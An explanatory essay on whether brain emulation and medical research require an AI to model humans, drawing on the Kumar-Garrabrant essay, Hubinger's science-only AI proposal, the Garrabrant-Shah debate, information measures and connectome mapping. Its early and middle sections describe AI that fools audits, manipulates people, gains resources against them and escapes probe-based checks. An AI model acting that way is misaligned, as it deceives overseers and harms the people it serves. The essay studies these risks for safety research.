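# Whether brain emulation and biomedical research require an AI to model humans

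## The rule against human models and the goals proposed for science-only AI

An AI system contains a human model if some part of it represents or predicts what people prefer, judge, think or do. For example, a chatbot tuned on people's ratings of its answers contains one. Some AI safety researchers want at least some powerful systems to contain no human models, because they think systems without them would be worse at deceiving people and easier to check. Under their proposed rule, the no-human-models restriction, developers would build and train a system so that it contains none. The obvious way to follow the rule is to confine the system to problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Such a system is called a science-only AI, or "STEM AI".

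Two of the tasks researchers propose for a science-only AI, emulating human brains and curing disease, concern human beings and so may conflict with a rule against modeling them. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a thought experiment about an AI that is forbidden to model human minds in great detail but can build molecular machinery. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases, and the operators use the device to copy about fifty researchers into software. Whether the AI broke the rule depends on what the rule forbids and why people wanted it.

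### The case for leaving people out

Much of the case against human models comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The essay uses "human model" broadly, to cover models that learn human values from what people say, do or approve of, models of the processes behind such behaviour, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking without aiming to capture preferences. Its leading example is narrower, a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a model captures how people evaluate outcomes, which can differ from what they would want on reflection, and much of the worry comes from that gap. Most of the essay concerns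 models like this predictor, which is very different from an emulated brain.

They give four reasons for caution, one of which is that human models make audits less independent. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people test it on made-up city data and like the designs. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, their approval is decent evidence that the designs are good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have fitted the designs to their approval, much as a student who studies past papers learns to pass the test. Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and patch the system are still selecting, more slowly, for designs that fool them.

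Developers may also implement a sound theory of safe AI incorrectly, and the resulting bugs can be worse in a system that knows about people. Its values may be wrongly encoded. If someone flips the sign of its objective, so that it pursues the opposite of the target, a system whose objective refers to human preferences does more harm than one that solves puzzles. A faulty system may also manipulate people, using a good psychological model to predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If a system has encoded human values correctly and cares about them, outsiders can threaten what it cares about.

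Mind crime is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant minds that exist inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally, in which case running it badly could wrong someone. In academic philosophy, *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) identifies two dangers that AI development should avoid: unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration.

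The last risk on the list is that a system that models people could end up with agent-like parts that nobody designed. People pursue goals, and predicting a goal-pursuing reasoner can turn into a search over possibilities that include other goal-pursuing reasoners. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

These reasons fall into two groups, and a project could address one without addressing the other. The concerns about audits and bugs involve information about people, and keeping that information out of the system resolves them. The concerns about mind crime and unexpected agents depend more on the chance that the system simulates something human-like, which an emulated brain is by design.

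Kumar and Garrabrant do not present the arguments as decisive, and they list difficulties themselves. The most awkward is that it is not obvious how people could use a system that proves theorems, or manufactures things atom by atom, to bring about a better future. Anyone who proposes a science-only AI therefore has to explain what it would be used for.

### What a science-only AI would do

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training proposal. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. During training, they would use transparency tools, which inspect a neural network's internal computations, to make sure those computations concern nothing outside these fields.

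The proposal relies heavily on the tools. Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the best-performing systems of this kind would probably have instrumental goals (goals that help with almost any other goal, such as gaining resources) that set them against people. Training on pure science does not prevent this, and keeping the model's attention inside the sandbox may not either, because a model that considers only sandboxed problems could still create other models that consider other things. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to rule out optimisation inside the model altogether or permit it only where it is fully myopic, meaning that it picks outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences. He hopes that the absence of human models will make either condition easier to enforce, since modelling an agent makes a model more likely to become one.

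Hubinger asks whether each proposal's finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for, which he calls performance competitiveness. He grants that confining a system to science could limit it massively. But he says that work on problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring economic gains well beyond those from any other form of advanced AI, and could solve major societal problems, for example by curing major illnesses. The resulting advantage might also fund heavy investment in aligning other, more broadly useful systems.

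A science-only AI cannot help align its successors, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. It might leave the world with technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. To reduce this problem, Hubinger later suggests directing the system at applications that could help with alignment, and the one he names is whole brain emulation. He adds that it is "quite unclear" how far this would be possible or would help. Emulation is included because it might restore the human understanding that the restriction removes, which is a fair reason to suspect that the goal and the restriction conflict. Hubinger does not discuss whether they do.

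Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a looser rule, under which an AI may model minds only as finely as some approved class of models allows, which leaves room for crude models of people. The rule also requires a reliable way to detect whenever the AI starts to model a human, or something else that humans have partly affected. For an AI working on human brain tissue, this would presumably happen almost constantly. In a comment on the entry, a sceptical reader disputes the premise, arguing that if a system is roughly under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble one way or another.

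*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a more recent design that, despite its similar name, restricts agency rather than human modeling. It builds causal theories of the world and answers questions from them, without acting on goals of its own. It is meant to separate the truth of a statement from what speakers, typically human ones, say about it, since speakers lie and make mistakes. That seems to require at least a rough model of the speakers, so a system can be scientific in style and non-agentic and still model humans.

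### Why brains and medicine

Emulation attracts safety researchers because emulated people could work on the alignment problem at high speed. In Arbital's thought experiment, fifty emulated researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed, so each gets about 27 years of working time per day. They might still fail to solve the problem, but they would have time to check their work. According to Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment*, 60 experts met in Berkeley in May 2024 to discuss how brain emulation and neurotechnology might guide the alignment of advanced AI.

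Research toward whole brain emulation may be dangerous before it succeeds. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a true human emulation would help humanity a great deal, but argues that research will produce partial emulations long before a whole one and that AI developers will use what they can from them. Arbital includes a similar event in its list of possible catastrophes, in which a complete scan of a human brain reveals the cortex's algorithms and unaligned brain-like AI soon follows.

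Arbital classes a cure for cancer as an event that is good but does not change the odds for alignment. Hubinger says a science-only AI might still be a perfectly acceptable substitute for someone who wants advanced AI mostly for its cures and wealth. Medicine and brain emulation also overlap as goals, since emulations could serve medical research. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that emulations would combine the manipulability of a computer model with the biological realism of an actual nervous system.

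Both goals also appeal because they look like natural science. Whole brain emulation means a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the framework that researchers still use. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the basic method, which is to scan one brain's structure in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The scan would have to supply a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Sandberg says that this would copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", and the hope of reconciling emulation with the rule against human models depends on copying a brain without understanding it.

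The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes an emulation from a good imitation, using the example of a simulation of a person based on their diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the simulation will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would reach the memory trace or report that there is none. The report's threshold for "whole brain" is at least 90% of the target brain's neurons.

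A biophysical model uses physical and biological quantities such as voltages, ion channels, synapses and molecules. A psychological model uses mental states such as beliefs, desires, perceptions and choices. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, a biophysical model describes which cells fire and which muscles contract, while a psychological model describes her as wanting water and believing there is some in the glass. Brain scans provide biophysical data, as do many medical measurements, such as hormone levels or the shape of a receptor. It therefore seems that an AI could do a lot of work on either brain emulation or biomedical research with no concept of thirst.

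### Two views of the odds

In February 2021 Garrabrant debated the question with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant's case rests on three possibilities: that an AI can solve physics problems in general without human models, that this is safer, and that it is enough to save the world. He gives the last a small but non-negligible probability. He still thinks the combination deserves a lot of attention, partly because few people work on it and partly because no other option satisfies him. By then his main reason for avoiding human models had shifted to oversight. He expects overseers to find it easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

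Shah also thinks the science-only route is unlikely to work, and is slightly more pessimistic about each step. He accepts that AI can do superhuman science in some areas without modelling people, and cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He would bet against getting general scientific reasoning this way, because a system that cannot learn to reason from people has to discover reasoning through something like evolution. He prefers approaches such as iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers repeatedly train an AI to learn from human experts who have AI helpers. Considering the whole plan and not only its risks, he thinks this alternative is "many orders of magnitude" more likely to work, where "many" means more than two, or over a hundredfold.

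That figure is a guess made in conversation, and the points the two agree on are probably more useful. Both think the science-only route is unlikely to succeed, and Shah too would like developers to push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Brain scanning came up as a possible use, but Garrabrant said he did not know how to get from a system that solves mathematical problems to reliable scanning technology. Donald Hobson, in the audience, suggested defining the task as getting as much information as possible out of an arbitrary lump of biochemicals. That definition does not mention humans, although the lump would be a person's brain.

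### Three separate questions

Does a task like Hobson's break the restriction? That depends on which of three questions one has in mind.

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about the people who designed them, so it seems almost no useful system could avoid all information about humans, let alone one that works on human tissue. Shah wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system holds any such information with a scale from 0 to 10. A ban on all such information would need some way to measure it, and the usual candidate is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing provides about another.

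Whether the AI needs a model of human psychology is closer to the fear behind the restriction, since a system that manipulates people has to predict their mistakes. Emulation might require only a model of synapses and voltages, and drug design only a model of molecules. The answer may also vary between tasks within a single project, such as building a scanner, reading the tissue, running the emulation and checking that it behaves like the original person. The last task looks hard to do without knowing how people behave.

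A science-only AI can acquire a psychological model from its training data even if its task does not call for one. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. For an AI trained on recordings of living human brains, the likelihood is probably somewhere between the two. Shah described how an AI could develop human models even without human data at the start. A capable enough science-only AI with goals of its own may seek more resources, look into the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about the people in it. He was not very worried about this in systems somewhat smarter than humans, but for systems far smarter than that, it made him find science-only AI the more frightening of the two approaches.

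## What it means for a system to model a human

Kumar and Garrabrant's predictor of people's approval clearly contains a human model, and a program that calculates the loads on a bridge clearly doesn't, so a good test should classify both correctly. A brain scan is harder to classify because the answer depends on the test. At least four tests are possible: whether the system represents human bodies, how many bits of information it carries about people, how many of those bits go beyond physics and general knowledge, and how many of them a particular reader could use.

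### Subject matter

The simplest test of whether a system models humans is whether it represents anything about human bodies. A reviewer could easily apply it by going through the training data and removing every file on human anatomy, genes or patients. The test would also rule out brain emulation and most of medicine. Even a model of a kidney would fail this test, though it is not a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

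The test also misclassifies the approval predictor, which may contain nothing about bodies yet is just what the restriction should forbid. A table of safe X-ray doses for human bone fails the test, though it would be no use to a manipulator. One could extend the forbidden subject matter from bodies to minds, but then someone has to decide whether a synapse belongs to the body or the mind, which is more or less the original question.

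### Mutual information

Counting bits avoids that decision. Let $X$ be the state of the AI system and $Y$ some fact about people, such as whether a certain person will approve of a certain design. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain $Y$ is, and for a fair coin toss it is 1 bit. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. The mutual information is the difference between them:

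$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose a person approves of half of all designs, so their verdict $Y$ has entropy $H(Y)=1$ bit. A predictor that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. It therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information on each verdict, while the bridge program provides roughly none.

Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information in two of their arguments, with a different $Y$ each time. In the argument about audits, it is the information that the system's outputs share with the human judgement used to audit them. In the argument about bugs, it is the information that the system's knowledge shares with human preferences. A person's brain scan might carry many bits about her hand tremor and few about her politics, so a figure in bits means little unless we know which human quantity it refers to.

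In the debate that Bensinger published, Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 and said he thought a system's place on it depended mainly on its task, not on the source of its training feedback. Garrabrant replied that feedback matters too if people judge how the AI reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves, because their judgements carry information about them. Shah provisionally accepted this for physics, where he guessed that such feedback would multiply the human information by ten, though he admitted he had made the number up. For sales or marketing he guessed an increase of 1%. An AI that traces neurons through brain images might therefore have a fairly impersonal task and still learn a good deal about the neuroscientists who supervise it.

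A reader's comment under the transcript suggests limiting an AI in a different way, so that it could model human social thinking only up to the age of five but could do physical tasks of any complexity. A number on a scale cannot express this limit, because it depends on which bits the system has rather than how many.

A useful system also can't reduce its modelling of humans to zero, because even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant call these traces "implicit human models", and expect more of them if the designers tuned the puzzles to stand in for problems that people care about. A task like transit design is hard even to state without some facts about the people who will travel. They also cite work by Shah and others on extracting human preferences from the state of the world, which people have already arranged partly to suit themselves. By the same reasoning,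 a collection of tumour images presumably reflects which cancers doctors look for and which patients can get to a hospital. Garrabrant said in the debate that he wouldn't worry much about the information that came in when designers took inspiration from human reasoning.

Donald Hobson, the audience member who suggested the lump-of-biochemicals task, objected that mutual information sets too low a bar. Garrabrant replied that he had not meant it as the metric for deciding whether a system models humans, only that whatever overseers could check for would share some of the same intuition. The bar does seem too low, because light that bounces off a person leaves faint traces on every surface in the room, so even the wallpaper has a little information about her.

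### What training data can add

Mutual information does come with a useful theorem about where knowledge of people can come from. According to the data processing inequality, if a system computes $t(X)$ from $X$, then

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

Processing can lose information about $Y$ but cannot add any. The inequality also holds for procedures that involve chance, as long as the random numbers are independent of $Y$. Training is such a procedure, so if an AI learns only from $X$, its finished weights cannot contain more information about people than $X$ did.

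The limit is not very reassuring for human tissue, because it may be high. If the wiring of a woman's brain shapes her choices, a scan of it carries information about them, and a system trained on the scan may retain that information. The limit is much lower for animal tissue. A system trained only on scans of mouse brains gets no information about what sets this woman apart from other people. It does get some information about people in general, since mice and humans inherited much of their brain organisation from common ancestors, and it could learn a rough model of fear or of learning from reward that fits humans fairly well. Still, a developer who wants to stay low on Shah's scale has a good reason to use animal tissue wherever it is adequate.

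The inequality applies to everything the system receives. If human experts label the mouse images or choose which ones to include, their labels and choices are part of $X$.

### Subtracting physics and background facts

Hobson's own suggestion was something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe. With $B$ for the background facts, the formula is

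$$I(X;Y\mid B)=H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid X,B)$$

A system with information about gravity can predict that a man who steps off a roof will fall. Plain mutual information counts this as information about humans. Conditional mutual information given $B$ leaves it out, because $B$ is already enough to make the prediction. The conditional measure is therefore closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowing about humans.

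The difficulty is choosing the background $B$. If $B$ contains only physics, knowing that the human heart has four chambers raises a system's score. If $B$ also contains general human biology, a medical AI can use such facts without raising its score. But if psychology textbooks are added, the score also leaves out much of what a manipulator needs to know. The choice of $B$ therefore settles most of the argument, and it would make sense to include only what the operators are happy for the AI to know.

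Garrabrant thought the right concept might be one that nobody has invented yet. In Bensinger's transcript he calls it "logical mutual information" and says it is not yet clear what the phrase means. He doesn't explain "logical", but it probably refers to a gap in standard information theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon. In that theory only uncertain outcomes carry information, so a consequence of known laws carries none, however hard it is to work out.

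*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. A short program can state both the rules and the learning procedure, so by Shannon's measure AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, even though the trained network is large and plays better than any human.

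Something similar could happen with knowledge of people. An audience member at the debate asked about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An AI could work out decision theory from axioms without observing any humans, but some of its conclusions may apply to them, since humans are agents. Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. Shah said that anyone who tries to exclude dangerous kinds of reasoning should probably exclude this kind too. Counting bits in Shannon's way, with or without background facts, would not detect that the AI had gained this knowledge.

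### Usable information

Cryptographers deal with the same gap between having information and being able to extract it. Encrypted messages intercepted by an army have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because a computer with no limits could decrypt them. In practice the army may learn nothing from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from this example and defines information relative to a reader with limited methods.

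Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods that the reader can use. Each method $f$ takes an observation $x$, or takes nothing (written $\varnothing$), and assigns a probability to every possible value of $Y$. The definition requires that the reader always be able to ignore $x$. A method's penalty is $-\log f[x](y)$, which is small if the method gave a high probability to what actually happened. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any of its methods can reach or approach:

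$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

Usable information is the improvement that the reader gets from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information. The arrow shows direction, which matters for a limited reader. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from their product.

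A toy brain shows how far the two measures can differ. It has two possible synapses, and the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether each is present. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The brain's owner chooses tea (1) if exactly one synapse is present and coffee (0) otherwise, so the choice is the "exclusive or" of the two bits, written $x_1$ XOR $x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 \cdot x_2$ | Choice |
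|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (coffee) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (tea) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (tea) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (coffee) |

The choice is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the rule and both synapses removes all of that uncertainty, so the wiring carries 1 bit of mutual information about the choice.

A linear reader can only multiply each input by a weight, add the results to a constant and turn the total into a probability. Its score for a brain is $a x_1 + b x_2 + c$, and a higher score means that tea is more likely. The two tea rows score $a+c$ and $b+c$, and the two coffee rows score $c$ and $a+b+c$. Both pairs add up to $a+b+2c$, so tea drinkers and coffee drinkers have the same average score whatever the weights. The reader does best with both weights at zero and a probability of one half for every brain, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. Its usable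 information is therefore $1-1=0$ bits.

If the same reader also receives the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ as an input, it can get every case right and extract the full 1 bit, because the choice is exactly $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, a weighted sum of its inputs. The product adds no information, since the two synapses already determine it.

Xu and colleagues describe this sort of gain as computation creating usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that a helpful feature makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information, so the inequality still holds. The second description suits brains better, since the preference for tea was already in the wiring.

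A brain scan can contain a person's psychology in a form that its holder cannot use until the holder's methods improve. A laboratory that stores scans under a rule about usable information might therefore comply this year and break the rule next year by installing better software, even if the scans stay the same. This could also happen unintentionally, since a network trained to predict brain activity may develop something like a usable model of the person's psychology without being designed to.

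Real brains also face exclusive-or problems. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the direction of the reward depended on two cues in this way. A linear decoder could read the direction from cells that combined the cues nonlinearly, but not from cells that each carried only one cue. The study adds that brains may be able to decode nonlinearly, in which case the single-cue cells would be enough. *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* mentions an argument that people who can put such a task into words can instead split it into two easy tasks and do them in turn.

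### Combining the measures

The toy brain also shows how screening datasets separately can fail. The first and second synapses each carry 0 bits about the choice on their own, even for a reader with no limits. If a laboratory recorded them in separate datasets and checked each one alone, both would pass, but a system trained on the two together could predict the choice perfectly. In Hobson's terms, $I(x_1;y)=0$ but $I(x_1;y\mid x_2)=1$, so background facts can raise the number of bits as well as lower it.

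*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a version that combines the limited reader with the background facts:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,X)$$

One estimates it by training a small predictor, or probe, on $B$ with zeros in place of the AI's internal representation, training another on $B$ and the representation together, and comparing their errors. If $B$ held physics and general biology, the comparison would show how much the AI's internals help predict people beyond what physics and general biology provide. This is probably the best available measure for a science-only AI, because it excludes falling bodies and heart chambers but still detects the approval predictor.

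Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as brain scans. Xu and colleagues prove that if the reader's methods are not too complex, the error in estimating usable information shrinks as the sample grows. But with neural networks nobody can be sure of having found the best method, as *Data Checklist* notes, so a low estimate may only mean that the probe trained badly. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the estimate also assumes that the probe is fitted and tested on data from the same distribution. A reassuringly low estimate for hospital patients might therefore not hold for the AI's operators.

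A bigger problem is deciding whose ability to recover information about humans should count. Xu and colleagues studied methods for "fair" machine learning, which try to remove attributes such as race or gender from data. On three standard datasets, they trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one class of neural networks, then tried to recover it with other classes. The hiding worked well against the class used in training but failed against the others. A safety rule should consider what the AI itself could recover at its most capable, using any tools it can build, and a weaker probe may miss some of that information.

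### Three cases

The table applies the four tests to a protein database, a stored human connectome and a running emulation of the same brain. For the tests that count bits, the human quantity is what one particular person would choose.

| Test | Protein database | Stored connectome | Running emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents human bodies | Yes, if it includes human proteins | Yes | Yes |
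| Mutual information | Close to zero | Probably high | No more than in its wiring, equations and inputs |
| Mutual information beyond physics and general biology | Close to zero | Probably high | Again no more than in its wiring, equations and inputs |
| Usable information | Close to zero | Low until methods improve | High for anyone who can question it |

The database describes molecules that people largely share, so it contains almost no information about any one person's choices. It does contain a little implicit information about the scientists who chose which proteins to study. A reader with unlimited abilities might work out something about human bodies in general from the proteins and the laws of physics, but no such reader exists. Only the subject-matter test is a problem, because AlphaFold, Shah's example of scientific AI that works without modelling people, would fail it for predicting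 human proteins.

A connectome is different because it comes from a particular person. General biology describes what human brains have in common, so subtracting it leaves what is particular to this brain, including traces of what the person has learned. How much of a person's behaviour the wiring alone determines is an open question, and the "probably high" entries rest on the assumption that it determines a good deal. Like the linear reader, an AI that has only traced the wiring has the synapses but cannot work out the choice from them. A good simulator would let it do so.

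If an emulation is deterministic, the data processing inequality implies that running it adds no information about the person beyond what was in the wiring, the equations and the inputs. But running it lets a reader extract information they couldn't get from the wiring. For example, they can ask the emulation whether it prefers tea or coffee and write down the answer.

Finzi and colleagues measured how much a limited observer can learn from data produced by much simpler programs. They used cellular automata, which are rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that update by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They ran each automaton for 48 steps and trained language models on 100 million tokens to predict the final row from the first. Although the rules were almost the same length, the models quickly learned the repetitive patterns of rule 15 and made no progress on those of rule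 30. On rule 54, the models kept improving slowly with more computing power and learned a lot of structure in the process.

Finzi and colleagues measure this structure by the length of a program, and call the measure epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they choose the program $P$ that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits still needed to describe the data with its help, $|P|+\mathbb E[\log 1/P(X)]$. The length of $P$ is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits measure what looks random to an observer with that time limit. A running brain is presumably more like rule 54 than the other two, since people are predictable in some ways and not in others. Someone who watched an emulation for long enough could learn its habits without tracking individual neurons.

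None of the four tests shows whether a computation is itself a person. Arbital treats that as a separate requirement and calls for a "nonperson predicate", a procedure that would reliably certify that a computation is not a person.

How much information the AI can use depends on its access to the emulation. If it only builds the equipment, as in Arbital's thought experiment, and never sees the output, the people who run the emulation get the usable information. If the AI can question the emulation, it can find out how the emulated person would respond to almost anything, without a theory of psychology.

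## Reconstructing neural circuits from brain tissue

The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the technical work of emulation into two parts. Scanning records which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, through what synapses and how strongly, which would correspond to reading the weights of an artificial neural network. "Functionalization" means working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. An emulation needs both, but scanning looks easier to do without an AI that models humans, because the software mostly handles pictures of dead tissue.

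### From tissue to wiring diagram

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski et al., 2024) presents the most detailed map of human tissue at this scale. The sample, H01, is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. The team quickly fixed it with chemicals, stained it with heavy metals to make its membranes visible under an electron microscope, and embedded it in resin. This stage involves no machine learning, though the choice of stain limits what can be detected at every later stage.

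The team then cut the block into 5,019 sections, each about 34 nanometres thick, roughly three thousand times thinner than a sheet of paper. A microscope with 61 electron beams photographed the sections at 4 nanometres per pixel. A single section could produce over 300 gigabytes of images, and the whole sample produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* compares the sample's size to half a grain of rice.

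Images of neighbouring sections never line up exactly, so a program compares small patches of the two images, calculates how far each patch has shifted, and warps one image to fit the other. These steps are geometric and would work the same way on other tissue, such as liver.

The next step is segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a cell. The team used a flood-filling network, a neural network that starts at a point inside a cell and fills outwards until it reaches the membrane. This produces many fragments of cells. To test whether two fragments belong together, the network starts again from a point in each, and if the two results agree, the program joins them. The network has learned what the inside of a cell looks like and where the cell ends.

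Reconstruction can go wrong by leaving one cell in pieces (a split error) or by joining two cells (a merge error). In the neurons that people proofread, only 13 of the 365,404 original fragments contained a merge error. Most errors arose when the fragments were joined, so the team made two versions of the map and corrected 104 neurons by hand in each. The version that joined fragments more freely needed an average of 400 merge corrections and 238 split corrections per neuron, while the more cautious version needed 257 and 504. The team used the cautious version for its analyses even though it needs more corrections in total, presumably because a false join creates circuits that don't exist.

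Software can find some false joins by itself. A neuron receives signals through its dendrites and sends them through its axon, and another network learns to tell the two apart by shape. If the network classifies one side of a branch as axon and the other as dendrite, the software cuts the branch where they meet.

The team trained classifiers to mark the sending and receiving sides of each synapse and to label it as exciting or inhibiting the receiving cell. The classifiers found about 150 million synapses. Manual checks of a selection of axons showed that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. Its accuracy in labelling synapse type was about 87% for excitatory synapses and 85% for inhibitory ones. Errors like these are tolerable in a survey of cortical anatomy, but in an emulation they would make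 about one synapse in seven have the opposite effect on its target cell unless they were corrected.

The last step is to label the cells. People identified most types by eye, and a network helped tell apart two kinds of glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) that look alike.

None of these steps uses information about what the woman thought or did. The software does learn from people's labels and corrections, but these mostly show how anatomists interpret blurry membranes, which would be of very little use for manipulating people.

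### Whole flies and a piece of mouse

A fly's brain is small enough to map completely. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the FlyWire map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Researchers and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting its segmentation. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, and Bock now wants to apply the method across biology.

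To see how good the result was, the team put 826 neurons through a further round of proofreading and calculated an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the volume assigned to a neuron that actually belongs to it, and $R$ is the share of the neuron's actual volume that the map includes. The average score was 99.2%, but of the roughly 130 million synapses the software detected, only 44.7% had their receiving side attached to a proofread neuron. Most of the rest are on thin twigs that nobody has reattached. These twigs receive most of a neuron's inputs but take up little space, so omitting them hardly lowers a score based on volume.

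In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, announced a neural map of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, say it covers the brain and central nervous system. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* calls it a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the number of neurons at 166,000.

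International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* describes how a generative model fills gaps between the imaged blocks with plausible tissue, so that a second model can trace neurons across them. The generative model has learned what fly tissue usually looks like, so what it adds is a guess. That is fine for following a thick axon, but riskier for features that make this fly different from other flies.

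Gerry Rubin, a senior scientist on the project, recalled that in the early 1970s a laboratory tried to map the neurons of a worm that has about 300 of them. It bought a giant computer for the job, found after about two years that the machine was nowhere near powerful enough, and went back to tracing neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers.

The largest well-known mammalian map comes from the MICrONS project, which also recorded the activity of neurons in the same mouse. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* gives the map's dimensions as 870 × 1,300 × 820 micrometres, a little under a cubic millimetre. Neural networks traced the cells, found the synapses and matched each synapse to the two cells it connects. People then corrected the result on a shared platform. As with H01, the software needs only the images and the corrections.

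### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* reports that H01 is one-millionth of a whole brain, so multiplying by a million gives a rough estimate for a whole brain. The microscope time comes from *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which reports that imaging a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took five microscopes almost six months. The number of corrections assumes that H01's 16,087 neurons need as much work per neuron as the 104 that people corrected in the cautious version.

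| | About 1 mm³ | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Image data | 1.4 petabytes | 1.4 zettabytes (1.4 trillion gigabytes) |
| Time on one microscope | About 2.5 years | About 2.5 million years |
| Corrections to the shapes of neurons | About 12 million | About 12 trillion |

FlyWire's 33 person-years of labour work out at roughly half an hour per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a 2026 article in Portuguese, so mapping one at the same rate would take about 20 million person-years. That is probably too low, because human neurons are much larger than fly neurons. Shapson-Coe and colleagues already consider H01 too large for any single laboratory to proofread by hand. The Harvard and Google researchers behind H01 ultimately aim to map a whole mouse brain, which would take an estimated 1,000 times as much data,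 according to Health Tech World's *Google and Harvard researchers map fragment of human brain*.

Better software can reduce the corrections needed. The Portuguese article mentions PATHFINDER, a recent system that uses synthetic data and AI to make reconstruction faster and more accurate, though people still have to validate the results. Tools like this are narrow image-processing programs, and building them doesn't require a powerful general AI.

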